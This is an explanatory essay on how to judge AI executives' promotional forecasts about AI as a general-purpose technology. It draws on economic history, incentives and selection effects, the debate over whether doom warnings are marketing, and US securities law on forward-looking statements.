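# Weighing promotional forecasts about general-purpose technologies against independent evidence

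## What is a general-purpose technology, and when is a forecast about one promotional?

A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that leads to further inventions in the fields that use it. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the standard examples. Many economists expect artificial intelligence (AI) to join them, as do the companies that sell it. The leaders of these companies forecast how far and how fast AI will change the world, and they gain if investors, customers and governments believe them. Readers therefore need a way to decide how much weight to give such forecasts and what other evidence to consider alongside them.

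On 2 September 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, spoke to ministers of the G20 group of large economies in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. He told them that keeping AI out of a country would be about as bad an idea as keeping electricity out would have been a hundred or so years ago. He prefaced the comparison by saying, "I'm biased, trying to talk my book here," according to Grabien's transcript, *A Country Rejecting Artificial Intelligence Would Be Similar to Rejecting Electricity*. (To talk one's book is traders' slang for praising what one already owns.) Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, urged the same ministers to treat AI like roads, electricity and the internet, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders urge G20 to embrace AI despite risks*. Sundar Pichai of Google has called AI "more profound than electricity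 or fire", a line that Afifi-Sabet (2026) quoted again in June in *Quote of the day by Google CEO Sundar Pichai*.

A minister in the audience could not have judged Altman's comparison of AI to electricity from his words alone. Electricity lit rooms, drove machines, took decades to transform factories, and made money for some of its suppliers. Altman did not say which parts of this history AI would repeat, or by when. It would also help to know what he had seen inside OpenAI that the ministers had not, and whether he would have given the same speech if AI were going to matter much less.

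The ministers were deciding how to regulate AI, not whether to ban it. The Trump administration reportedly hoped they would sign the "Carolina Principles", a pact for hands-off regulation, according to Gizmodo's *AI CEOs Try to Persuade World Leaders*. A country can adopt electricity and still argue for years about the wiring code. Altman said of AI, "You have to use it," but acknowledged that governments could regulate it in different ways and could build data centres or rent them, according to Prokerala's *Rejecting AI like rejecting electricity* (2026).

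### What makes a technology general-purpose

In 1995, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg identified three traits of a general-purpose technology. It is pervasive, meaning that many industries use it, and it has room for continual technical improvement. It also has what they called innovational complementarities: it makes invention more productive in the industries that use it, and those inventions make the technology more valuable.

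*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same traits and shows why all three matter by comparing the light bulb with the dynamo. Nearly all work needs light, so the bulb spread almost everywhere and made people more productive. But once every workplace had good lighting, the gain was complete. As a hypothetical example, if better light makes an hour of work 3% more productive and takes thirty years to reach every workplace, productivity grows about a tenth of a percentage point faster each year for those thirty years, then returns to its old growth rate. Output per hour stays 3% higher than it would have been without the better light.

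The dynamo turned the motion of a steam engine into electric current, which wires carried to a motor elsewhere in the building. Factories had been distributing that power with belts and shafts, so just replacing these with wires saved energy. The larger gain came when firms realized they could put a motor anywhere a wire could reach, and rearranged their factories accordingly. Each follow-on invention like this boosts growth temporarily, as the light bulb did, and a series of overlapping boosts can last a long time. The core technology also keeps getting cheaper and better, which prolongs the growth further. The distinction between the light bulb and the dynamo is less clear than this suggests, because demand for electric light led to central power stations, as Baily and colleagues note.

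They add a further category, inventions that improve the process of inventing, and give the compound microscope as an example. They think generative AI (which produces text, code or images) looks like both a general-purpose technology and an invention of this kind.

Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar published a long list of general-purpose technologies in 2005. Baily and colleagues' adapted version has sixteen entries, from the domestication of plants, around 9000 to 8000 BCE, to the internet. It also includes writing, the three-masted sailing ship, and ways of organising work such as the factory system. This breadth makes it more reasonable to classify AI alongside farming. But the compilers chose only technologies that had already succeeded, so the list can't be used to estimate how often promising candidates fall short.

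Classifying AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, also gives us little basis for predicting how much it will do in the next five years. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) thinks that AI probably qualifies, but that the full effects of such technologies come only after a broad reorganisation of the economy. At the end of 2025, Kishtainy judged AI's contribution to productivity so far to be modest.

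### Four kinds of claim

Forecasts about AI tend to run together four claims that need different evidence.

One kind of claim is about capability, or what the technology will be able to do. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that can figure out novel insights, and that 2027 might bring robots that do tasks in the real world. Tests and demonstrations can provide evidence for or against such claims.

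Another kind of forecast is about how many people and firms will adopt the technology. Altman's remark to the G20 that every person in every business will need AI is an example. The relevant evidence is usage records and surveys.

Claims about output and jobs concern the whole economy. At the same Chapel Hill meeting, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, put the gain at 20 to 30% of the global economy. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said human-level AI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution. Both remarks appear in an AFP report on TechCentral.ie. Economists can eventually check Musk's figure against national accounts and employment data.

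The last kind of forecast is about what the sellers will earn. In a talk to people who finance infrastructure, transcribed in Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, Altman described intelligence as a utility like electricity that customers would buy from OpenAI on a meter. The G20 ministers heard the same analogy, but here it is a forecast about revenue.

A forecast of what a technology can do may come true while a forecast of its effect on output fails. The economic historian DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* (the initials stand for modern advanced machine-learning models), offers Amazon as an example. To sell a product today, Amazon needs a website, a warehouse and a truck, plus the people who run them. If it adds an AI model that shoppers can talk to, it also needs AI programmers and large computing centres to sell the same product. Suppose a hypothetical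 retailer ships 1,000 parcels for every 100 hours its staff work, and running an AI assistant takes another five hours. If the assistant works and customers like it, but the retailer still ships 1,000 parcels, output per hour falls from 10 parcels to about 9.5.

DeLong does not regard that fall as real, because shoppers get a better service that the statistics don't measure. Measured productivity would rise if firms needed fewer workers for the same job, or found new things that people will pay for. The example also leaves out that statisticians count a new data centre as investment, so GDP can rise during construction. Still, it shows how a widely used technology can do everything its makers promised without changing the output figure that a forecast refers to.

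A similar gap appeared in the data for 2025. By then, AI models had matched people on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI systems. Yet Baily and colleagues cite a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 80% of firms using generative AI reported no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. That figure is now old and describes the gap at only one moment.

Sellers' earnings can also diverge from the other outcomes. In *Tech CEOs want the world to embrace AI*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Altman told the G20 meeting AI would need much more infrastructure to avoid becoming a high-priced product. If companies build that infrastructure and then compete on price, AI could reach everyone and raise output a great deal while its sellers make thin profits. The same optimistic forecast may therefore turn out right for an investor or a labour minister, but not for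 both.

### Forecasts, targets, pitches and reports

A forecast is a statement about what is going to happen, which events can prove wrong. A sentence with "will" in it can also be a target, which is something the speaker means to bring about. Missing a target may reflect a change of plan rather than a misreading of the world. A sales pitch is an attempt to get the listener to do something, and a report of present fact can be checked today.

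In a policy paper, OpenAI (2025) described AI as a foundational technology like electricity and said that its partnerships will help countries build data centres and provide a customised ChatGPT for their citizens. The statement about partnerships is worded as a forecast, but it is partly a plan and partly an offer. By contrast, Mark Zuckerberg's complaint to the G20 that Meta cannot find enough skilled tradespeople, which TechCentral.ie also carried, is a claim about the present. Zuckerberg had a reason to make it, since his speech was a plea for more data centres, but anyone can compare it with vacancies and wages in the building trades.

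Speakers often mix claims about present usefulness, future capability and effects on society. Altman told the G7 summit in June 2026 that the question of whether AI is useful "has been settled". He also expected "astonishing power" from the systems of the next year or two, which would be capable of changing people's lives more than anything had "since the harnessing of electricity" (The Star, *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants*, 2026). The remark about usefulness reports a present fact. Most listeners would accept it, and they can then easily accept the other claims too. The remark about astonishing power forecasts a capability, with a rough date but no measure. The comparison with electricity is about effects on society, and on a close reading it has no date, because the year or two refers to when systems could reshape life, not when they would.

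Some statements are hard to classify as anything but promotional. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Altman said OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. That may be true in some sense, but nobody has a scale for testing it.

### What a stake does and does not show

A promotional forecast is a prediction by someone who gains if others believe it. This stake may be money, influence or reputation. The definition depends only on whether the forecaster stands to gain, so a promotional forecast can be sincere and correct.

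There are decent reasons not to dismiss a promotional forecast on sight. Whether AI transforms the economy does not depend on who predicted it. People who expect a technology to matter also tend to work on it or buy shares in it, so their stake is often a result of the belief rather than its cause. Insiders also have information that outsiders lack. In an interview in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), Altman spoke of very rapid progress and of models "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". OpenAI's staff work with new models before anyone outside does, so they are well placed to make such a remark, though outsiders would struggle to check it.

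A speaker's stake changes how much a listener learns from a statement. If a chief executive would praise a product to ministers whether or not it deserved the praise, the praise alone tells them little. It can be hard to know whether that is the case. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, have both softened their earlier warnings about jobs. Amodei once said that AI could replace half of white-collar jobs, and now calls it a multiplier of jobs. They may have changed their minds because of the evidence or because of growing public hostility to AI, and their statements alone are not enough to tell which.

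Independent evidence comes from people whose income and standing do not depend on the answer, though hardly anyone is independent in every respect. It helps to ask who pays them. Four economists wrote *Generative AI at the Crossroads*. Two work for the Federal Reserve Board and two for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, and neither institution sells AI. McKinsey sells advice on using AI, so it could benefit from publishing optimistic findings. It could also benefit from a survey in which most firms have yet to see a benefit, because those firms may hire it to help.

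Anyone who wants to test an unreleased model needs the developer's permission and will probably want it again next year, so even a tester with no financial tie to the company may hesitate to publish a harsh assessment.

A writer can also get a particular headline by choosing which survey question to report. In the same McKinsey survey, a large share of respondents said AI had cut costs in particular parts of the business, so "most firms see no effect on earnings" and "many firms report savings" are both fair summaries of the responses.

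Reputation is the stake that people most often overlook, because it affects critics as much as promoters. A scholar known for arguing that AI will spread slowly could lose credibility in a boom. DeLong, who was not selling an AI product, described workplace AI assistants as "glorified autocomplete engines", a judgment that is now badly out of date. DeLong's argument about measured productivity may well still hold, but the mistake shows that people outside the industry can be poorly informed about the technology.

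### Resolution criteria

None of this helps much without a resolution criterion, which is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding afterwards whether a forecast was right. A usable criterion names the event, the deadline, the measurement or source that will show whether the event happened, and preferably a judge other than the forecaster.

In written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025, Altman said OpenAI was confident of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, during President Trump's time in office. The forecast has a deadline, January 2029, and a stated level of confidence, but it doesn't predict an agreed event, because people define AGI in different ways. When the deadline comes, people will be able to reasonably disagree about whether the forecast came true, some pointing to what the models can do and others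 to what they cannot. Altman also recalled that his co-founder Greg Brockman told senators in 2016 that AGI was probably between 10 and 100 years away. No one could show that range to be too optimistic until 2116.

A forecast that gives numbers can still be ambiguous. AFP paraphrased Musk's 20 to 30% as an increase in the size of the global economy of roughly $20 trillion to $30 trillion "per year". This could mean that annual output will end up about a quarter larger than it would otherwise have been, which is a large but imaginable gain. It could also mean that the economy will grow by a quarter every year, which has no precedent. At that rate, it would double in a little over three years and be about nine times its present size after ten.

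Hedging words also make forecasts hard to test. A forecast that "2027 may see" robots at work is compatible with any outcome. "Likely" is better, but a single miss cannot refute it, since likely things sometimes fail to happen. If a forecaster attaches a probability to each of many predictions, others can at least score the record.

Independent forecasters need criteria just as much as promoters do. DeLong endorses an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI might add around 1% to American GDP over a decade. The estimate has a number and a time limit, which makes it more specific than most of the speeches in Chapel Hill. But the 1% is relative to an economy without AI, which nobody will ever observe, so any test of it has to rely on another estimate of what GDP would have been without AI.

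A forecast can have tight criteria and be easy to resolve but still concern something few people care much about. Benchmark results are the easiest thing to score, but Baily and colleagues point out that researchers disagree about how much benchmarks reveal about practical work.

Altman's comparison of AI with electricity could be made testable. One version might be that the five G20 countries using AI least in 2026 will grow at least one percentage point a year more slowly until 2036 than the five using it most, according to World Bank figures. This version is still flawed, because countries that adopt AI early also differ from the others in wealth, schooling and much else, so a gap in growth could appear for other reasons. A fair test would have to compare countries that were growing at similar rates beforehand, and someone would have to decide before 2036 what counts as using AI.

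## What do AI leaders gain or lose by what they say?

The head of an AI company usually speaks to more than one audience. Remarks meant for ministers also reach investors, customers, engineers looking for work and rival companies, and any of them may respond in ways that benefit the speaker financially.

Companies that spend far ahead of their revenue depend heavily on investors. In late 2024, Amodei said that if Anthropic could not produce more powerful models, "we've failed deeply as a company". Time took this as a sign of how much AI companies have staked on continued progress. Their suppliers also gain from investors' confidence. In September 2025, Huang predicted on a podcast that OpenAI would be the first "multitrillion-dollar hyperscale company", as Roytburg (2025) reported in *Jensen Huang doesn't care about Sam Altman's AI hype fears*. OpenAI runs its models on Nvidia's chips, so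 it can use money raised on the strength of such forecasts to buy more of them. A year later, Huang told a Goldman Sachs conference that he was "an informed investor" who needed "a sure thing". He also acknowledged that a company's shares often jump when Nvidia invests in it, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).

Forecasts can also bring in customers. By January 2025, Altman was predicting that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, would soon join the workforce (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025, *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*). An employer who believed him had a reason to sign up with a supplier of agents, such as OpenAI, before competitors did.

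What AI leaders say can also help them hire. In July 2017 Amodei, then an ordinary employee of OpenAI, described its safety team on a podcast from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The team consisted of Amodei and one colleague, with a third person about to start, and he said they were "trying to build up a team". *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes the interview to show that Amodei's worries about AI are old. The podcast was also a good place to recruit, because Amodei wanted people who shared those worries.

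Much of what AI leaders say about policy is meant to influence it, and they disagree about what it should be. Huang told Axios in July 2026 that Washington should stop letting "science fiction" about AI shape its decisions, because overreacting could slow adoption. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries that governments will act too slowly. Either policy would affect how many chips Nvidia sells and what Anthropic has to do before releasing a model.

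Some statements are mainly about rivals. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company in 2021 and have presented it as the more careful of the two. In September 2026 it said it would "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension" (Fortune (2026), *'Gambling with our lives'*). Huang criticized other chief executives in May 2026, saying that some had a "God complex" about AI and that their apocalyptic warnings could cause shortages of critical workers (Ma (2026), *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*). Presumably he meant that people will not train for jobs they expect to disappear.

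There is a little evidence of how executives discuss this in private. In 2017 OpenAI's policy adviser, Page Hedley, gave executives a presentation on how AI labs might form a coalition to avoid an arms race. Alexander quotes Hedley's later account to the *New Yorker*, in which Greg Brockman kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" This is one person's memory of an argument from years earlier, in which Hedley opposed Brockman.

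### Sutskever's change of view

If a forecaster's opinion changes when their source of funding does, the funding may be the reason. In *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024), Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor suggest that this happened to Ilya Sutskever. As OpenAI's chief scientist, Sutskever was probably the best-known proponent of scaling, the idea that models will keep improving as developers make them larger and train them on more data with more computing power. In late 2024, after leaving OpenAI to run a start-up called Safe Superintelligence, he told Reuters that the 2010s had been "the age of scaling" and that everyone was now looking for the next thing.

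The essay offers a tentative explanation ("Perhaps that is why") for Sutskever's change of message. While he was at OpenAI, the company needed to raise money for ever larger models, so it helped to say that size was what counted. His new company had far less capital, and investors would have little reason to back a small competitor unless they thought new ideas might matter more than size.

A change in the evidence would explain Sutskever's shift about as well. That autumn, at around the same time as the funding changed, news outlets reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into trouble with their next models. Many other insiders changed their public position within the same few weeks, including people who had not changed employer. Narayanan and colleagues argue that developers had just found they could improve results by letting a model compute for longer before it answers,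 which gave them a face-saving way to admit that the old method was in difficulty. But that is a different motive, and it makes Sutskever's move to a new company less important. He also hadn't quite given up on scaling, and told Reuters that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever".

Sutskever had a motive, and his view changed in the direction you would expect from that motive. The evidence of bias would be stronger if he had formed the new view while still at OpenAI and kept quiet, or if he had gone back to the old one after raising a lot of money.

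Narayanan and colleagues use the episode to argue that people should stop deferring to insiders about the future of technology. They accept that company staff see unreleased models, but estimate that this puts them at most a few months ahead, because several companies are close to the frontier and some publish their work. A lead of a few months helps less with a forecast about three years from now than with one about next spring, so the argument is weaker against insiders' short-range claims about what models will be able to do. It is strongest against claims about AI's effects on society, which, as Narayanan and colleagues point out, depend at least as much on business decisions and public tolerance as on engineering.

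### Exaggeration, sincere bias and selection

An AI leader's forecast can be too optimistic for at least three reasons, and only one of them involves dishonesty.

The dishonest one is strategic exaggeration. An executive thinks a breakthrough is five years away and tells investors two.

An executive with a sincere bias believes their own two-year forecast, partly because it is pleasant to believe when their colleagues do too and the value of their shares depends on it. Narayanan and colleagues describe insiders as living in a bubble and "readily consuming the hype they sell to the world".

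Selection could make people at AI companies more optimistic than other researchers without distorting anyone's thinking. In March 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, suggested that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to take a job at a company trying to make them work. Barfield (2025) reported the remark in *Startups and academics clash*, alongside a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. More than three-quarters of the respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, while the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were saying AGI was near.

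Selection alone can create a large gap between forecasts inside and outside AI companies. Suppose 1,000 researchers honestly guess how long AGI will take to arrive, with 200 each saying 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 years. Half of the five-year group, a fifth of the ten-year group and a twentieth of everyone else then join AI companies. The median forecast is 5 years among the 170 who join and 20 years among the 830 who don't. A journalist who interviews both groups will find a sharp disagreement, though nobody has lied or changed their mind.

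The example also shows why agreement among many insiders is weaker evidence than it looks, since they became insiders partly by agreeing. They could still be right that AGI is five years away, in which case the companies have hired people who predicted it correctly.

Belsunces Gonçalves argues that venture capitalists, who fund young companies in the hope that a few will grow enormously, encourage founders to overpromise. If so, founders who make modest forecasts may never get the funding that would lead people to quote them.

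These biases call for different checks. Internal documents and personal investments can expose exaggeration, because people who exaggerate in public speak or act differently in private. Neither would reveal a sincere mistake, since someone who believes a mistaken forecast will repeat it in private and invest their own money in it. The best check for selection is what a person believed before joining the industry. Alexander reproduces part of an October 2013 discussion in which Amodei, who did not yet work in technology, debated how to reduce the risk from superintelligence with people who were worried about it. This makes it hard to argue that Amodei made up the worry to sell Anthropic's products, though it doesn't show that the worry is justified.

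### Are warnings of catastrophe a kind of marketing?

Most promotional forecasts are about benefits. Some AI leaders also say that their technology might kill everyone, and people disagree about whether that is promotion too.

The argument intensified in September 2026. On the 8th, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." According to Fortune, the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement. On 12 September, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down (Zhou, 2026, *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*).

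Some critics replied that warning of AI's dangers helps sell it, because danger implies power. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, the communication scholar Serazio (2026) argues that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. Another criticism is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm happening now. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) says people are being asked to ignore data centres and the use of AI in war.

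Some critics also suspect that companies want rules that favour them. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that companies in effect say "this is so dangerous that only I can operate it", and leave everyone dependent on them. The timing of a call by Anthropic for a pause has fed this suspicion. On 4 June 2026 the company published a report that called on leading labs to slow down or pause, days after it had reportedly filed confidentially to go public at a valuation near $1 trillion, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). A pause would roughly preserve the companies' relative positions, which would suit whoever was ahead. It would also hold back the growth that investors were being asked to pay for, so the timing could support either a self-interested or a sincere reading of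 the call.

Huang made two versions of the charge that month. At the Goldman Sachs conference on 10 September, he said there was so much talk of cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch some products, and asked, "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" Then, in a CBS interview, he said there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 and that the people predicting it "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". He admitted that he did not know the reasons, but suggested that AI companies wanted relief from existing laws (Hong (2026), *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*). That suggestion is hard to reconcile with Amodei's proposals, which, according to Hong, include independent safety evaluators and international cooperation.

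Huang also has a stake in this, since, as Axios points out, he can sell more chips if AI grows and governments restrict it less. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang was "talking his own book" but that he also thought Huang was a genuine optimist about technology. In January 2026 Huang had complained that pessimistic messages were "scaring people from making the investments in AI" that would make it safer and more useful, according to Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026). By September he was saying that fear creates demand. Both could be true, since fear might lead companies to buy security software and also keep investors away. But anyone who thinks fear drives investors away should be cautious about concluding that AI companies spread it for profit.

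Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the name for the critics' case, "criti-hype", in a 2021 essay. LeCun (2023), one of the inventors of modern AI methods, summarised it as work that magnifies a new technology's imagined dangers and feeds on the hype of its advocates. Vinsel's idea was originally about critics. For example, a scholar who warns that an app can control minds has accepted the seller's claim that the app is powerful and disagrees only about whether that is good. Vice later applied the term to talk of AI doom, and said that people tell you such things when they are selling something. That stretches the idea, because a company that frightens people in order to sell to them does so deliberately, whereas an academic who repeats a company's boasts without checking them is mistaken. In either use, the label fits only once someone has separately established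 that the danger is imaginary.

The main reply is that warnings also hurt the companies. Coxon's posts prompted Senator Bernie Sanders to say he would introduce legislation to pause AI development, the companies' main line of work, and ban superintelligence. Sanders cited the builders' own admissions in support. President Trump, meanwhile, rejected calls for more regulation. If the companies wanted mild rules that would protect them from competitors, neither response had offered that by the end of September. Warnings don't affect every company equally, though. They may hurt the industry as a whole and still help the one company that has built its reputation on being careful.

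Some of those who give warnings have also left their jobs. Alexander lists several, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, even though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. That is strong evidence that he believed his warnings. Coxon's case is less clear. Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions, but Bode (2026) says in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and employees usually earn their shares over several years. A resignation can also show, at most, that someone is sincere. Narayanan and colleagues say that earlier whistleblowers revealed new facts about OpenAI's safety procedures, but were mostly speculating like everyone else about how dangerous the models were.

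People without shares in AI companies say similar things. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 10% or higher. Alexander also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computer science's highest prize with LeCun and now warn about AI full time. Alexander counts both as independent of the big companies, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to give his warnings. These examples count against the view that the fear began as a sales campaign. Together, the Grace survey and the one Barfield reports suggest that academics agree more with AI companies about how dangerous advanced AI could be than about whether present methods will produce it.

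A different objection, from the economist Dean Baker (2026) in *The Big Whine*, is that AI leaders should shut their companies down if they believe what they say. He compares them to a fertiliser company that announces its product is a terrible carcinogen and goes on making it by the truckload. The obvious answer is that closing Anthropic, unlike closing the fertiliser plant, wouldn't end the danger, because OpenAI and the Chinese labs would keep running. That is why Amodei has asked for everyone to slow down together. It's a reasonable answer, but any company in a race could use it to justify carrying on, however great the danger.

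Alexander calls the stories about corporate plots "clearly false", and his evidence counts heavily against the idea that companies invented the danger. It is weaker evidence against Serazio's claim that the warnings are part of the sell, "intentional or not". People can sincerely believe a warning and still choose when and how forcefully to give it, and a company can benefit from the warning even if nobody intended that.

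### What close reading can and cannot show

Two recent academic papers study how AI leaders write about the future. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI is a case of "deep hype". Ordinary hype surrounds a product and collapses if the product disappoints. Deep hype promises that civilisation will be transformed at some indefinite date, so there is never a point at which the promise has failed, and money and attention can keep flowing. The paper divides the vagueness of these promises into nine kinds of uncertainty. Four are about the technology itself: what AGI is, what it would be used for, when it will come and how it will make money. The other five are about its consequences for government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. The paper uses the phrase "wishful worries" for imagined threats that draw attention away from present ones.

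This is a useful account of how a forecast can stay attractive for years without being tested, but it has problems as evidence about AI. The paper assumes that AGI is not technically feasible, which is much of what people are arguing about. It also dates the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training to six days after a Senate hearing that took place that May. Some of its own examples can be checked quite easily. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. That forecast has a date and a probability, even if people will argue over the definition of AGI.

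In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, and finds the same four moves in both. Each writer denies being a prophet but makes prophecies anyway. Amodei, for example, warns that AI companies talking about the benefits of AI "can come off like propagandists", then predicts a doubling of the human lifespan. Each writer also presents AI as the next step in human history instead of the result of decisions by particular companies. Each concedes risks but doesn't limit any predictions because of them. Finally, each makes his company seem essential to the good future without discussing its revenue or competitors.

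Barkett concludes that something about running a leading AI company pushes people to write this way, because two rivals with different temperaments produced such similar texts. Barkett does not accuse either writer of bad faith. Selection could explain the similarity just as well, if people who already saw the future this way were more likely to end up running such companies. Two essays chosen because they are alike in kind are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

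This sort of analysis is good at finding what a text leaves out, such as a date, a competitor or an alternative, and at showing whether a caveat changes anything that follows it. It can't tell us whether the predictions are accurate, because the text of Amodei's essay is the same whether or not AI eventually doubles the human lifespan. Barkett accepts this, and says the point is not that Altman and Amodei are wrong. The paper also doesn't measure whether the essays persuaded anyone, which would take a study of readers.

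### The stakes of critics and sceptics

People who argue that AI forecasts are exaggerated also have something to gain from being believed. Bode's attack on the doomsday panic opens with a request for paid subscriptions. Serazio mentions his latest book in his article. A saved copy of the essay by Narayanan and colleagues has an advertisement above the text for a book marketed as a way to "separate genuine advances from AI hype". The money involved is tiny next to a trillion-dollar share offering, but the incentive may be just as strong for a writer who lives on subscriptions.

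Academics need grants, students and conferences. Belsunces Gonçalves presents deep hype as a contribution to hype studies, a new field that held its first conference in September 2025 and would have less to study if AI companies' forecasts proved accurate. Researchers who study catastrophic risk have the opposite incentive, since their funding depends on the risk seeming real.

Past positions may be the strongest stake, because a critic's reputation rests on them. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told the Senate in 2023 that AGI was not close, and when the company released GPT-5 in 2025, he argued that AI no longer seemed to be getting much better (Wilkins, *Long Way to The Top*). AI's progress since then has made that judgment out of date.

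LeCun's stake has grown. He now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, according to Alexander, and says he isn't worried about catastrophe. But in early 2025, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he was already saying that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI. If Amodei deserves credit for worrying before there was money in it, LeCun deserves the same credit for having this doubt before he ran the company.

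Sceptics are also more credible when they say something their audience may not want to hear. In December 2024, for example, when much of the press was declaring that scaling was dead, Narayanan and colleagues wrote that this was premature and that a newer method could bring rapid progress in the short term.

### What a motive proves

Huang says the chance that AI ends the world in 2030 is zero. Coxon says the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Huang would sell fewer chips if governments acted on that belief, and Anthropic may benefit from seeming to make something so powerful. These motives don't make either claim false. The chance must be either zero or more than zero, so one side is right about that despite having something to gain.

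A speaker's motive is a reason to give less weight to their unsupported claims, but not to any argument or measurement they provide, because a listener can check those without trusting the speaker. Nearly everyone in this dispute has a motive, and the same motive can often explain opposite statements. A company that wants investors, for example, could play down a danger to reassure them or play it up to impress them. It is more informative to ask whether a person held the view before it benefited them, kept it after the benefit ended, or gave something up to express it. The answers help show whether the person is sincere, but a listener still needs evidence about AI to judge whether the person is right.

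## Are claims in legal filings more reliable than claims in interviews?

Legal filings are more reliable than interviews about a company's present, such as its revenue or what its product can do. An executive who exaggerates in an interview usually faces no consequences, but if the same exaggeration appears in a prospectus, the legal document that offers shares to the public, buyers can sue without proving that anyone meant to mislead them. The advantage is much smaller for forecasts, because US law is lenient about them in almost every setting. Companies also promote themselves in filings.

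### What a false statement can cost

Much of what AI leaders say is too vague for a court to treat as false. Courts call such talk puffery and hold that no reasonable investor would rely on it. In 2009, a federal appeals court in New York rejected a complaint by JPMorgan Chase shareholders about the bank's praise of its own integrity and risk management, partly because the praise was too general. Altman's remark that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe would probably count as puffery too.

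Specific falsehoods are legally riskier, even in interviews. Rule 10b-5, the general anti-fraud rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), covers statements in connection with buying or selling securities, whether on a podcast or in a filing. But investors who sue under it have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the falsehood cost them money. A minister who adopts a bad AI policy after hearing a speech has no claim under the rule, because it protects only people who trade securities.

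Forecasts get extra protection from the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Its "safe harbour" blocks private lawsuits over a listed company's forward-looking statements in two main situations. In one, the company has identified the statement as forward-looking and attached meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. In the other, the investor cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. Because the Act joins these with "or", several appeals courts have held that meaningful warnings protect even a forecast the speaker did not believe. The safe harbour does not stop the SEC from bringing its own case. It also excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public.

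Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is stricter. It applies to the registration statement (Form S-1) that a US company files to go public, including the prospectus. If the statement misstates a material fact (roughly, one a reasonable investor would care about), or omits one that readers need to avoid being misled, people who bought the shares can sue the company without showing intent or carelessness. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they show that they investigated properly. Suppose a buyer pays $100 in the offering and sells at $70 after the truth comes out. The claim is for $30, but if the company proves that $20 of the fall came from a general market slump, it owes only $10.

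Even Section 11 is mainly about facts. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. The company can still be liable if it never held the opinion or if it hid something about the basis for it. One of the Court's examples was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. Courts have applied similar reasoning to forecasts. A company can therefore be liable for reporting 2,000 large customers it doesn't have, but not for wrongly predicting 20,000 by 2030 if it believed the prediction and was honest about its reasons.

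The safe harbour doesn't cover IPOs, so companies going public in the United States usually leave numerical forecasts of revenue and profit out of the prospectus, because a missed forecast could lead to a lawsuit. As a result, the document with the strictest liability tends to contain few forecasts that anyone could test.

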